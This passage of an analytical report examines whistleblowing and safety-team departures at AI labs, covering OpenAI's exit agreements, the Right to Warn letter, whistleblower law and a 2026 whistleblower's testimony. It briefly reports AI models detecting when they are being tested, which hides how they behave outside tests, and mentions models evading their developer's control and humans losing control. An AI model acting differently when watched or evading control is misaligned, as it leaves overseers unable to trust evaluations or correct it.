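OpenAI could also punish a critic by stopping them from selling their units. Units in an unlisted company are worth little to someone who can't sell them, so this threat could do almost as much damage as the threat to cancel them.

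Employers often pay departing employees to promise silence, usually with severance they would not otherwise receive. OpenAI offered its departing employees only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Most people signed the exit agreement, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, did not. He estimated that his units made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and told The New York Times that they were worth about $1.7 million. On those figures, the family had roughly $2 million and would have had about $300,000 left without the units.

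His refusal is better evidence of conviction than most resignations. He had already left, so a dull job, a bad manager or a rival's offer can't explain the refusal. Signing would have let him keep the money, and he would mainly have lost the freedom to criticize OpenAI.

But he also wrote that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. The sacrifice therefore shows how much he valued being able to speak, but not that he had a particular safety failing to reveal. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could not publish everything he knew.

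Kokotajlo probably kept his units, because OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's, whether or not they had signed. He could not have counted on that when he refused to sign, so it hardly weakens the evidence.

### What executives said they knew

Altman responded the day after Vox's first report. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for doing so, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

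Vox then published documents signed by Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap. Altman had signed the holding company's founding documents in April 2023, including the clauses that let OpenAI cancel vested units. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Lightcap had signed an agreement with the secrecy terms. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the cancellation clauses.

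That suspicion is reasonable, but Altman's signature shows only that he had the chance to read the clause. Chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared. It is harder to believe that Kwon didn't know, because the letter stated the condition plainly. Whatever the two men knew, the company's staff had been using the provision to press people into signing, and somebody senior must have approved that.

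Within a week, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had signed. It made an exception for mutual clauses, which also bar the company from criticizing the employee. It did not promise at that point that critics could always take part in share sales, but a spokesperson said former employees had been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and the company didn't expect this to change.

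Other labs besides OpenAI had such terms. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, that it was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. Google's equivalent was the lifetime promise that put Sofia Liguori at legal risk when she spoke out.

### What a former employee's silence was worth

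A hypothetical example shows how much a clause like OpenAI's can distort what outsiders infer from silence. Suppose an outsider initially puts the probability of a serious safety failing at 20 percent. If free to speak, a former employee who has seen a failing would do so with probability 0.5, and one who hasn't would criticize the company anyway with probability 0.1. An outsider who assumes former employees are free to speak would lower the estimate to about 12 percent after one leaves silently, and to less than 0.1 percent after ten independently decide to stay silent.

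Suppose that an exit agreement cuts both chances of speaking by a factor of ten, to 0.05 and 0.01. One silent leaver then lowers the probability only to about 19 percent, and ten lower it only to about 14 percent. Where people can lose their shares for criticizing the company, even many silent departures are very weak evidence of whether those who left were content.

Before May 2024, outsiders could not have known to use the second set of numbers, because the agreement forbade former employees to mention the agreement itself. If the ban on criticism had been public, people would at least have known not to read much into former employees' silence.

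The agreement also affected which critics the public heard. Someone with savings or unusually strong views might have refused to sign, while a colleague who had the same information but also a mortgage might have signed. The few who spoke were therefore probably richer or more alarmed than the average person who left.

William Saunders, a safety researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when people asked him why. In June, after the company released former staff from restrictions in their exit agreements, he publicly signed a letter about AI risk. It isn't clear how much of his earlier silence the agreement explains, but it would have been a mistake to take that silence as reassurance.

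### The Right to Warn letter

That letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI changed its exit papers. Its 13 signers were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. They fall into these groups:

| | Signed by name | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1, at Google DeepMind | 4, at OpenAI |
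| Former employees | 6 | 2, from OpenAI |

Every current OpenAI employee who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, even though the company had just apologized for its exit papers. Thirteen signers are far too few to represent several thousand employees, but their anonymity suggests that people inside OpenAI who agreed with the letter still thought it risky to be identified, which was the signers' complaint.

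The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested financial benefits.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let people raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
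4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is by far the most demanding because it would let an employee release confidential material after deciding that the proper channels had failed. A company could accept the other three and still reject it.

The signers also gave a legal reason for the letter. They wrote, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

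The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Their support lent weight to its argument about risk, but none of them worked at OpenAI, so their endorsements are not evidence of what had happened there. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees.

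The signers described no specific incident in the letter. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but that is a judgment about the company's attitude. The signers may have withheld details because of their confidentiality agreements or had no single event in mind. The letter is good evidence that they thought the channels for reporting danger were inadequate, but weaker evidence of any particular danger.

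### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements broke federal law by requiring employees to get its consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to waive their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations.

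The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An agreement can itself violate the rule, even if the company never enforces it and nobody had anything to report. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC generally doesn't say whether it is investigating a company, so its silence on this complaint isn't evidence for or against OpenAI.

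A claim of this kind is unusually easy to check, because anyone with the contracts can see whether they contained an exception for regulators. The whistleblowers' motives therefore matter much less, since an angry former employee would hand over the same document as a public-spirited one. Motives would matter more for a claim that OpenAI was reckless, which is a matter of judgment.

### Twelve former employees in court

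In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They feared that OpenAI's planned restructuring would end the nonprofit's control of the business. According to Fortune, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had drawn them to it. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the motion for them.

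The twelve knew what OpenAI had told them when it recruited them, though they had little expertise in how a court should treat a charity's assets. If OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to persuade researchers to join, some may have accepted worse offers than they could have got elsewhere.

Todor Markov, one of the twelve, raised the exit agreements again in a three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's exit practices, Fortune (2025) reported. The accusation calls for some caution because Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, but he made it to a court, where a deliberately false statement can be a crime. Altman has maintained that he did not know about the provision.

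Less than two weeks later, several of the same people signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against the restructuring. Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, for example, signed that letter, the court brief and the Right to Warn letter, so adding up the signatures on all three would overestimate how many former employees have criticized OpenAI.

The nonprofit kept its power to appoint the company's directors, so the critics got part of what they wanted. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated with OpenAI over the plan, and they had legal power over it that former employees lacked.

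### Jacob Coxon's testimony about Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, the best-known AI whistleblower of autumn 2026, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a model (paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). In posts that more than 100 million people saw overnight, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

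Coxon also gave up equity, but unlike the equity Kokotajlo risked, it had not vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees there receive their first vested shares after six. Had he stayed until November, he would have held vested shares when the company listed on the stock exchange. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which could lose value if governments followed his advice and slowed the industry. His financial interests therefore give little reason to doubt his sincerity.

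Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He did report some things from his daily work, such as models that detect when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to know how they will behave outside tests.

The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward and asked Coxon to appear. He testified on October 5. According to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, the hearing lasted more than ten hours, and its 106 speakers included people who had recently left OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

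Coxon told the council that AI companies had a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later. He thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and said this could end in human extinction, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He had a better view of the technology than most people, but this is a forecast, since no employee can observe how the AI race will end.

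Anthropic made no immediate comment when Coxon resigned, but its employees did, and they largely agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but also set out how Anthropic would go on building. At the hearing, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta said that they were focused on safety and that their systems were already improving people's lives.

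Companies rarely respond to a whistleblower this way. paddo concluded that the two sides had never disagreed about the facts, which seems mostly right. Amodei and Coxon both think the danger is serious, but they disagree about whether a company that believes this should stay in the race. Hubinger's reply shows that a senior employee could say something very unflattering about Anthropic and keep his job, at least when the chief executive roughly agreed with him. Silence from Anthropic's staff on this subject is therefore somewhat more informative than silence from OpenAI's former staff was in early 2024.

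### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival or a foreign government could use details of how a lab trains its models, and criminals could use a description of an unfixed weakness. Employees may also see one alarming test result without knowing about the safeguards around it. And people write more frankly about risks if they don't expect their words to become public, so leaks could leave managers and directors knowing less about those risks.

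OpenAI appealed to this kind of duty when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three researchers dispute OpenAI's account.

These reasons justify confidentiality clauses much better than non-disparagement clauses. A confidentiality clause stops a former employee from publishing a training method, while a non-disparagement clause stops them from saying that a published safety policy is inadequate, even though saying so reveals no secret. Companies have one fair argument for non-disparagement clauses, which is that they often can't answer a misleading accusation without disclosing private personnel records. But a lab that asks the public to trust it with a dangerous technology should accept some unfair criticism.

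The Right to Warn signers accepted most of the case for secrecy, since their third principle made an exception for trade secrets. The remaining disagreement is about information that is both secret and alarming, such as a failed safety test on an unreleased model. Reporting such information to a regulator in confidence avoids most of the harm of publishing it, provided the law protects the employee who reports it.

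### What the law protected in late 2026

American whistleblower law developed around particular offenses, such as fraud and unsafe workplaces, and no federal whistleblower statute deals specifically with AI. California passed a state law that does in September 2025. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

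| Law | Who may report | What | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies; managers; colleagues able to investigate | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general; federal authorities; managers; colleagues able to investigate | In force since January 2026 |
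| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities; Congress; managers | Bill introduced in May 2025 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, former workers and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels; authorities; sometimes the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |

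SB 53 partly addresses the Right to Warn signers' complaint because it lets an employee report a danger even if no law has been broken. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from making such a report, or punish the employee for making one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

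The statute's definitions narrow its protection considerably. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Most lab employees don't have the safety duties needed to qualify for protection.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, would reach further, covering people in any role as well as contractors. It would also prevent employers from using employment agreements to make people waive their rights. The bill does not appear to have become law, and in October 2026 ABC News described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

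The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the law. Ignoring a serious danger may be such a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But member states apply the directive through their own laws, so a researcher employed in San Francisco can't rely on it. Neither can most of Google DeepMind's staff in London, although a British law of 1998 protects certain disclosures about danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the employer hasn't broken the law.

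These laws would have given Coxon little help if Anthropic had wanted to punish him for speaking. SB 53 protects only employees with certain duties, which he probably didn't have as a pretraining researcher. He warned the public and a city council, and neither is on the law's list of recipients. He was worried about where the whole industry was heading, which is hard to describe as a specific danger at one company. California's older law protects employees who testify at a public hearing, but only about suspected violations of law.

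New York's city council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law, ABC News reported. This could compensate employees for lost equity and make it easier for them to come forward, much as the SEC's rewards do. It would also give them a financial reason to accuse their employer, so investigators would need to rely more on documents and less on the whistleblower's apparent sincerity. The proposal would not help an employee who finds a danger that is not yet illegal, because there would be no fine to share.

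## Departures from safety teams

Few of the safety researchers who have left AI labs complained to a regulator or testified about their employer. Most took another job, and many gave only brief public explanations for leaving. Journalists have often counted departures instead, but a count means little without knowing how big the team was, how many employees leave the company in an ordinary year, and who else was trying to hire the researchers.

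### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, and the colleagues with whom he founded Anthropic soon followed. They included his sister Daniela, who had managed engineering teams before becoming vice president of safety and policy, as Steven Levy recounted in an interview with her.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei rejected the common explanation that the split was caused by OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and its move into commercial products. He pointed out that he had helped commercialize GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust.

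By his account, the founders left because they had a view about how to build AI safely, had lost an argument and were loyal to one another. Money is a weaker explanation because, although their shares have since made them very rich, in 2021 they were leaving senior jobs at an established lab for a company with no product.

Their exit also gave later dissenters at OpenAI another lab to join. Jacob Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but later criticized both. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

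### Superalignment and the 20 percent promise

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the chips and running time that researchers need to train and test models. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

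Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that the team never got anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. They said executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20 percent. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, for example, it had to provide 20 by July 2027, and it could have provided five a year or left most of them to the last year. At five a year, the team would have received about four units by the time it closed. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, published on daily.dev, reports that a New Yorker investigation found the team received 1 to 2 percent of compute. If that means 1 to 2 percent of the original 100 units,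 the team got between a quarter and a half of those four units. If it means a percentage of OpenAI's total compute, which was growing, the shortfall was smaller.

Ten months into a four-year promise, OpenAI had refused the team's requests for compute and then closed the team, though it had not strictly broken the promise. It later told US senators that it had pledged the compute to "AI safety" over several years. Under that interpretation, work by any safety team could count toward the pledge.

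Leike's stated reasons match what Kahn's sources described. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point", as OODA Loop quotes him. He also complained that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had lost a dispute over resources, which he said mattered to him because of safety. Within weeks he was working on similar problems at Anthropic, so leaving probably didn't hurt his career.

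Sutskever gave a different explanation. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him. But he had not returned to work since the vote to dismiss Altman, and OpenAI's exit agreement still forbade criticism. His praise is therefore weak evidence that he was satisfied. Fortune (2024) reported that his new company soon raised $1 billion, about $100 million per employee.

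Kahn's sources disagreed about whether the failed attempt to remove Altman had hurt the team. Five said its problems with compute got worse afterwards, while one said it had struggled from the start. If that source is right, OpenAI's leaders had neglected the team even while its most powerful advocate was still there, and punishment for the vote doesn't explain the refusals.

### The claim that half the safety staff had left

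Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo's count covered people who studied the long-term risks of such systems, not employees who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

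The estimate came from one former employee who had left four months earlier. He still had friends working on AGI safety there, so he was well placed to make a rough count, but he was also a critic and published no list.

Kokotajlo's figures imply 14 departures, and Goldman's article makes that number plausible. Goldman names eight people who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo and William Saunders bring the total to 12.

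Kokotajlo's starting figure of 30 is harder to check. Kahn's figures put the Superalignment team at about 27 before its two leaders left, so a total of 30 would include only about three people from the rest of the company. OpenAI also had an AGI Readiness team and other researchers with similar interests, so Kokotajlo may have used a narrow definition or counted at a different date. If the group had 45 people, for example, 14 departures would be 31 percent of it, not 47 percent.

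Other outlets soon altered the claim:

- Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* applied the numbers to the Superalignment team alone and described Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, as a former member.
- Fortune (2024) later wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had gone, which sounds like a much larger group.
- Obsolete's *End of an Era* turned "nearly half" into "more than half".

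The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* said the departures "likely stem from disagreements" about managing the risks. Kokotajlo suspected something similar, but he couldn't speak for everyone. He said the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder whom Goldman listed among the departures, had publicly written that he was moving to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and hands-on research, and that a lack of support for alignment at OpenAI was not the reason. He may have been polite, but someone else's guess isn't enough evidence to list him as a protester.

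### Comparing the wave with ordinary turnover

OpenAI does not publish its turnover. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that studies career data, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic.

At OpenAI's departure rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people, or 12.5 percent, in eight months. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 left between January and August 2024. If each person had decided independently and left at that rate, the chance of losing at least 14 would be about 1 in 220,000.

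The safety researchers who left OpenAI did not decide independently. Two of their leaders left in the same week, and the company closed their team. Rivals also wanted to hire these researchers more than they wanted most other employees. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as to move the other way.

If people with these skills normally left at twice the rate, or 25 percent in eight months, a given group of 30 would have about a 0.8 percent chance of losing at least 14. OpenAI had around 1,700 employees by October 2024, according to Obsolete, enough for 56 groups of that size. The chance that at least one of them would lose that many people by luck would be more than a third, so a reporter who looked for the worst-hit group after the fact would quite often find one with such losses.

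That calculation probably favors OpenAI too much, since people were already watching its safety staff before the exits began. Departures in 2024 were very likely well above normal turnover. But closing any team would lead people to leave, so the extra departures don't establish that they left over safety concerns.

Senior people were leaving other parts of the company too. Fortune reported that by September 2024, only three of OpenAI's 11 original co-founders remained, one of them on leave. Mira Murati and two important researchers announced their departures on the same day that month.

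Growth also had a large effect on the share of staff working on safety. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. If 30 of them worked on AGI safety, they made up 3.9 percent of the staff. The 16 who remained when the company had 1,700 employees made up 0.9 percent. Kokotajlo seems to have counted only how many of the original group were left, so the 0.9 percent figure would be too low if OpenAI had hired replacements.

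### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team studied the risks of AGI, including that a few companies would control most of the technology, and ways to reduce them. Brundage wrote that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Obsolete interpreted his post as a sign of "larger frustrations." That may be right, but Brundage was not a longstanding opponent of Altman. He had been among the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return.

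OpenAI said it would move the team's members to other teams. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that about half of them left the company instead. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI but that she didn't see any that would let her do the work she wanted.

The size of the team isn't public, so "half" could be three people or ten. But judging by SignalFire's figures, fewer than 2 percent of OpenAI's employees leave in a typical month, so the closure must have caused most of these exits. Someone who cared mainly about money could have taken another job at OpenAI and kept earning shares. Those who left apparently valued the particular work more than the employer, unless a rival had made them an offer.

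The Mission Alignment team is a much weaker example of lost safety work than Superalignment. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026, transferring all seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo called it the apparent successor to Superalignment, but a count of lost safety researchers that includes both teams combines quite different jobs. Superalignment's researchers had run experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. Mission Alignment largely explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, and also helped check that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission, Data Phoenix reported.

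Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned about five months later, after nearly nine years at the company. He did not tie his decision to any single incident and planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026).

### Public resignations in 2025 and 2026

Achiam was one of four senior people in safety or ethics roles whose departures from OpenAI became public in July and August 2026. Sandhini Agarwal had led safety teams, Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar had been head of ethics for less than a year.

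Many business leaders also left in the same period. Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) together name seven executives in product, science or business roles who had announced their exits since April, including Brad Lightcap and OpenAI's second-in-command, Fidji Simo, who had health problems. One of Axios' sources called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but it isn't clear whether the source meant the safety staff too.

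Four of those 11 departures were in safety or ethics. If such jobs made up a tenth of OpenAI's senior posts, four or more of the 11 would come from them by chance only about one time in 50. If they made up a third, four would be about the expected number. Reporters also chose which departures to mention, and a safety leader's exit is more newsworthy than an equally senior salesperson's.

Two resignations in one week of February 2026 show how a headline can merge different complaints. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails had walked away from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, had objected to advertising in ChatGPT. Her concern about manipulation and privacy was reasonable, but it was not about losing control of AI. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, reported that Mrinank Sharma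 had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and developed defenses against bioterrorism. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", only some of them related to AI.

Sharma also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar read this as a hint that Anthropic's practice differed from its public statements about safety. Sharma may have meant that, but the sentence doesn't accuse Anthropic of anything specific. He said he hoped to study poetry, so he probably didn't leave for a better offer from a competitor.

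Nolan noted that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff before Coxon resigned that September. Coxon gave more specific reasons than Sharma, and his colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks both backed him. Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said researchers had no reliable way to align these systems. Marks had a job and shares to protect, so his agreement is better evidence about opinion inside Anthropic than a second resignation would have been.

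There is less evidence about the other two labs. Mills wrote that researchers at Google had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Even long-serving employees usually have some unvested shares, so leaving may still have cost them money. Several others left Google DeepMind over military contracts. At xAI, co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. He spoke warmly of the company, and his exit was not a protest.

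### What people did next

A person's next job helps to test the reason they gave, though it seldom settles the matter.

| Who left | Stated reason | Next step | Other plausible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | A different vision of how to build AI | Started a rival lab | Loyalty to one another; control of a new company |
| Sutskever, 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Started a rival lab | A lost fight with Altman |
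| Leike, 2024 | Safety neglected; too little compute | Joined Anthropic | A lost contest over resources; a better offer |
| Schulman, 2024 | Alignment and hands-on research | Joined Anthropic | Unspoken disagreement |
| Campbell, 2024 | No suitable work after her team closed | Left the company | Dislike of its commercial direction |
| Achiam, 2026 | Work on safe AI outside a major lab | Independent work | His team's closure; a wider change of leadership |
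| Coxon, 2026 | Reckless racing between labs | Public warnings | Few, as he gave up shares and soon urged others to quit |

Leike's new job doesn't refute his complaint about OpenAI. A researcher who thinks one lab is careless has a good reason to join one they think is more careful, though someone with only career motives might make the same move. A switch to a better-paid job unrelated to safety would have counted against him. Schulman's departure from Anthropic after about six months is a reason for caution, because people who can change jobs freely sometimes do so for ordinary reasons, even if they care a lot about safety.

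Hirschman's concern that the best-informed critics leave first applies strongly to these teams. Leike knew which experiments OpenAI had refused to support, but after he left in May 2024 he could no longer see whether things had improved. Kokotajlo already relied partly on friends for his count. Outsiders may learn more in the weeks after a resignation, but the company loses someone who could have objected internally. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only member of his team with enough influence to secure its compute.

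### Whether the work moved to other teams

OpenAI has usually replied that a team's work continues after the team closes. It called the Mission Alignment change routine and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say what their new positions were, according to Particle's *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that safety required rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn thought they were putting more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to control future ones.

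Some independent evidence supports the company. Kokotajlo said several people from the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He had little reason to make OpenAI look good, so he was probably right.

Combining the teams is sensible in one respect, because safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can find problems earlier and try out solutions on the model itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and that Heidecke left after that change. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles were increasing the demands on safety. The drawback is that the executive who weighs a safety team's objections against research deadlines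 is now also responsible for those deadlines.

Staff records could show how much of Superalignment's work continued, if they included how people spent their time as well as their job titles. Suppose that 20 of the 25 people reassigned from the team were still at OpenAI a year later, and that each spent half their time on the old problems. The company could truthfully say that most of them still worked on superalignment, but the effort would have shrunk from 25 full-time researchers to the equivalent of ten. Published research would also help in estimating the remaining effort, though a lab may keep its best safety work private, and papers often appear long after the work is done.

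Whether safety staff can delay a release also matters. Fortune's sources said OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. A larger safety staff wouldn't help much if managers gave it so little time. A useful record would show how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one.

Outsiders can check continuity of leadership more easily, and OpenAI's record there is poor. When the company spread its work on preparing for dangerous capabilities across several teams, it said a Safety Advisory Group chaired by Agarwal would oversee all of it. OpenAI planned to rotate the chair each year, so a new chair was expected, but by August 2026 both Agarwal and Heidecke had left the company. The deadline for OpenAI's original promise of compute is July 2027, when it could publish how much of its 2023 compute went to safety research and which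 projects it counted.

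## Disputed dismissals

People who resign choose when to leave and what reason to give. When a company dismisses someone, both sides give their own account of why. The former employee would rather be seen as a whistleblower, while the company would rather the public saw someone who broke the rules. Google's dismissals after the Project Nimbus sit-ins led to such a dispute. These cases are hardest to judge when they involve safety or ethics staff, because criticizing the company's products and discussing them with outsiders can be part of the job.

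### Timnit Gebru and the paper on language models

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. They and several co-authors wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which discusses the energy needed to train large language models, the biases these models absorb from internet text, and the risk that readers will mistake fluent writing for understanding. In November a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

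Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. If Google refused, she would work out a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women in Google's AI research group, complaining about how managers had treated her and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. On December 2, Kacholia answered that Google accepted Gebru's resignation and wanted her to leave at once, because parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

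Google and Gebru disagree about three things:

- **Whether she resigned.** Google says she did. Gebru says she had only offered to discuss a leaving date, and that Google fired her.
- **What was wrong with the paper.** Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had submitted it for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at the last minute, and that they normally looked for confidential material and didn't judge how well a paper covered earlier research.
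- **Why she had to go.** Google pointed to her conditions and her message to the list. Gebru believed the company was punishing her for criticizing its technology and its treatment of women and minorities.

The exact wording of Gebru's emails would settle most of the first point. If she set conditions as both sides describe, she had threatened to resign, and Google then ended her employment on a date she hadn't chosen, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation. Google's internal review records could settle much of the second point by showing how many papers passed with a day's notice and how often managers demanded a withdrawal over missing references. Outside reviewers accepted the paper and a conference published it in March 2021, so its gaps can't have been very serious by academic standards, though a company may set its own.

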